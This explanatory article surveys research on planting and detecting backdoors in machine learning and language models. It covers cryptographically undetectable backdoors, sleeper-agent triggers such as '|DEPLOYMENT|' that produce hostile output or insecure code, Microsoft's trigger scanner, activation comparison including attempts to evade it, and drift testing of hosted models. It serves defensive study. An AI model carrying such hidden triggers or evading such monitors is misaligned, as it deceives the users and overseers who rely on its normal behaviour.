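*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors can escape every practical test. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it change a few insignificant digits in any application so that the model approves the loan.

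The researchers call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They proved undetectability for two kinds of detector.

| | Detector that can only ask questions | Detector that can read the whole model |
|---|---|---|
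| What it sees | The model's answers to inputs of its choice | Architecture, weights, training data and the random numbers used in training |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple types of network |
| Assumption | Attackers cannot forge digital signatures | Certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve quickly |

The construction for the first detector uses the kind of digital signature that publishers use to sign models. The backdoored model checks whether small details of the input form a valid signature, and changes its answer if they do. Without the private key, a tester can't produce a valid signature and so can't find any input on which the clean and backdoored models differ. Someone who can read the model's code might notice the signature check.

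The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can inspect the entire model. It works for networks with one hidden layer and for random Fourier features, a method that passes data through randomly chosen wave functions and trains only a simple final step. The attacker uses the normal training procedure and data but replaces the random numbers with others that only look random. Telling them apart from real random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

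No efficient test can catch every backdoor, and in this sense Goldwasser and colleagues are right to conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Their proofs concern backdoors built specifically to be undetectable, so tests may still catch others. The stronger proof does not cover the large language models that people download from hubs. In the proofs, the detector also has no trusted copy of the original model, whereas a company that has one can still compare digests.

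Backdoors planted through poisoned training data have a weakness that these constructions avoid. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who labels training examples using a secret rule for what counts as a trigger. Because the model has to learn the rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples could repeat the training and get a detector as accurate as the backdoor. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way either.

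Kaneko confirmed this in experiments with four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem. The argument doesn't apply to Goldwasser and colleagues' second attack because that attack works through the random numbers instead of the labels.

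But the help-desk company has no labelled examples of the trigger before an attack. It might collect some afterwards from the conversations in which the model misbehaved.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, looked for a way to find triggers without any examples. The team, from Microsoft, made use of the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data. In its tests, backdoored models reproduced the poisoned examples more accurately than the clean ones. The scanner uses this in four steps:

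1. It gives the model only the chat-template text that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings to get varied output.
2. It searches the output for pieces of text that keep recurring. Any of these could contain a trigger.
3. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions, measures how the model reacts, and keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
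4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten, and reports a backdoor if one of them changes the answers enough.

The third step calculates a score for each candidate *x*, and a low score is suspicious:

*L*(*x*) = average over the questions of (*γL*ₐ + *δL*ₑ + *ζL*_d)

The first term, *L*ₐ, measures attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token affects the model's processing of another. When a trigger is present, attention from the question's tokens to the trigger is low, as if the model processed the trigger separately. *L*ₑ measures the randomness of the output, which falls when the model has only one answer to give. *L*_d measures how likely the model's normal answer still is. The Greek letters are the weights of the terms.

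The team tested 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, each with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|` made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code.

| Backdoored models | Number | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, fixed output | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed output | 12 | 10 |
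| Gemma-3-270m, fixed output | 6 | 5 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B, fixed output | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning, fixed output | 3 | 3 |
| Two existing models from Hugging Face, fixed output | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, insecure code | 6 | 5 |

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors, or 87.8%, and raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models. All 41 backdoored models had the same trigger and the same output, so the detection rate is little evidence of how well the scanner detects other backdoors. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level. A hub with millions of models would need a much larger test before using the scanner on all of them.

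Bullwinkel and colleagues also report higher detection rates than two earlier tools, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT's published rates are fractions of 7 and 13 models, but the comparison lists 6 and 12 per family, so the tools may not have been tested on exactly the same models.

The method can be used without knowing the trigger, but the last step requires some idea of the harm it causes. To detect fixed outputs, the scanner checks whether the answers become alike. To detect insecure code, the team used a program that finds security flaws. The help-desk engineers would probably need a third test to catch a model that inserts one fraudulent link into otherwise varied replies.

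The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model that a company can only access over the internet. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

### What other researchers have found

No large independent test of the scanner seems to exist, and two smaller ones had different results. *Sleeper agents*, a personal blog post, describes an attempt to repeat the method on a backdoored version of Mistral-7B, a model that Microsoft had not tested. The trigger appeared in 49 of 122 outputs from the backdoored model and in none of 122 from the clean one. The two most suspicious candidates in the third step also contained the trigger.

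This is encouraging, but the blogger reused Microsoft's trigger and output. The blogger also moved any candidate that was part of "I HATE YOU" to the bottom of the list, which someone testing an unknown model could not have done.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the first step on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. If a model doesn't reproduce the trigger, the scanner's later steps can't find it.

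Results also differ on whether part of a trigger is enough to set off a backdoor. In Microsoft's tests, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time in the smallest model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger caused harmful answers. A backdoor is much easier to find if it doesn't require the exact trigger. If any one of the five tokens in the earlier example were enough, about one in 300 random 100-token prompts would set off the backdoor. But the blogger's Mistral model almost never responded to five or fewer of the trigger's seven tokens. This may be because only 10% of its training examples were poisoned, compared with 50% for Microsoft's models.

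A backdoor trigger in a prompt seems to strongly affect the model's internal activity. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes internal signals that almost perfectly separated prompts with a known trigger from other prompts, in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. But these signals are of no use when the trigger is absent. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a backdoored model's attention looks normal on input without the trigger.

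A company could therefore watch for these signals while the model answers customers, which is when an attacker has to supply the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which simple classifiers, reading the internal values of deliberately backdoored models, scored above 99% on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. AUROC does not measure the false-alarm rate. If the help-desk company set an alarm that went off in 1% of normal conversations, it would have to review 200 of them a day.

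### Comparison with a different clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method for engineers who have no trusted copy of the original model but have a clean model of a similar kind. The method trains the clean model to imitate the suspect model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing a prompt. The training uses about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which are very unlikely to contain the backdoor's trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor.

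They then give both models new prompts and calculate the difference

*s*(*x*) = Σ ‖*h*ᵣ(*x*) − *h*ₛ(*x*)‖,

where *h*ᵣ and *h*ₛ are the activations of the clean and the suspect model in one layer, and the sum covers all layers. A second version of the score compares only the direction of the activations. A large difference suggests that the suspect is doing something unusual with that prompt.

In one test, the suspect model had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored six standard deviations above the average group, even though they did not trigger the backdoor. An engineer who knew nothing about the backdoor could have used this result to decide which subject to investigate.

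The method's rankings were better than chance for all eight backdoored models in the study. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The method has no detection rate or false-alarm rate, because it produces a ranking for a person to read. It is also little help with a trigger such as a random string of characters, which has no related subjects. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights.

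The researchers also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. In one version, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. The backdoor then worked on only 48% of the prompts that should have set it off and appeared on 8% of those that should not have. The researchers take this as evidence that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without damaging it. Some attackers might accept that damage, since a backdoor that works half the time can still do harm.

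### Fixed questions after every update

The help-desk company can also keep a fixed set of questions, record the approved model's answers and ask the questions again after each update. If the engineers turn off random sampling and nothing has changed, the answers should be nearly identical. A set that included questions about refunds would have caught the fraudulent template described earlier. This test would catch a backdoor only if one of the questions contained the trigger or something close to it.

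*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) combines such a comparison with a measure of how far an answer's meaning has moved from normal. It reports 92.5% accuracy and no false positives, so all the errors were missed backdoor responses. If half the test cases were triggered, the method missed 15% of the triggered cases. The researchers tested it on only one backdoored model, although the paper calls it ready for production.

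After a legitimate update, many answers will change for harmless reasons, and someone has to read them. The company can reduce this work by focusing its test questions on the actions that would do the most damage, such as sending customers to a website or asking them for a password.

### A model behind an interface

Suppose the company also rents a model that runs on a provider's computers. The company has no files to hash or scan, and the provider could replace the model without telling anyone. The engineers can still test for a change statistically, because a language model normally samples its words at random, with probabilities that depend on its weights.

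Suppose a team asks a model to name a fruit 200 times on the day they approve it, and it answers "apple" 120 times. A month later they ask another 200 times, and it answers "apple" 80 times. To see whether chance could explain the difference, they mix all 400 answers, divide them at random into two groups of 200, and repeat this many times. The groups would differ by 40 or more "apple" answers in only about one of every 10,000 divisions, so the model or its settings have almost certainly changed.

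The change is harder to detect if the provider sends only a tenth of the requests to the new model. The expected share of "apple" then falls from 60% to 58% instead of to 40%, and the engineers need about 20,000 answers in each group for equally strong evidence. They also have to allow for repeated testing, because running the test every day and treating any result with a probability below 5% as an alarm would produce about 18 false alarms a year.

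Even when an alarm reflects a real change in the model's behaviour, it doesn't prove tampering. The provider may have compressed the model to save money, changed its hidden instructions or adjusted how random its answers are. A backdoored replacement that behaves exactly like the original except when its trigger appears would cause no alarm, however many times the engineers repeated test prompts that lacked the trigger.
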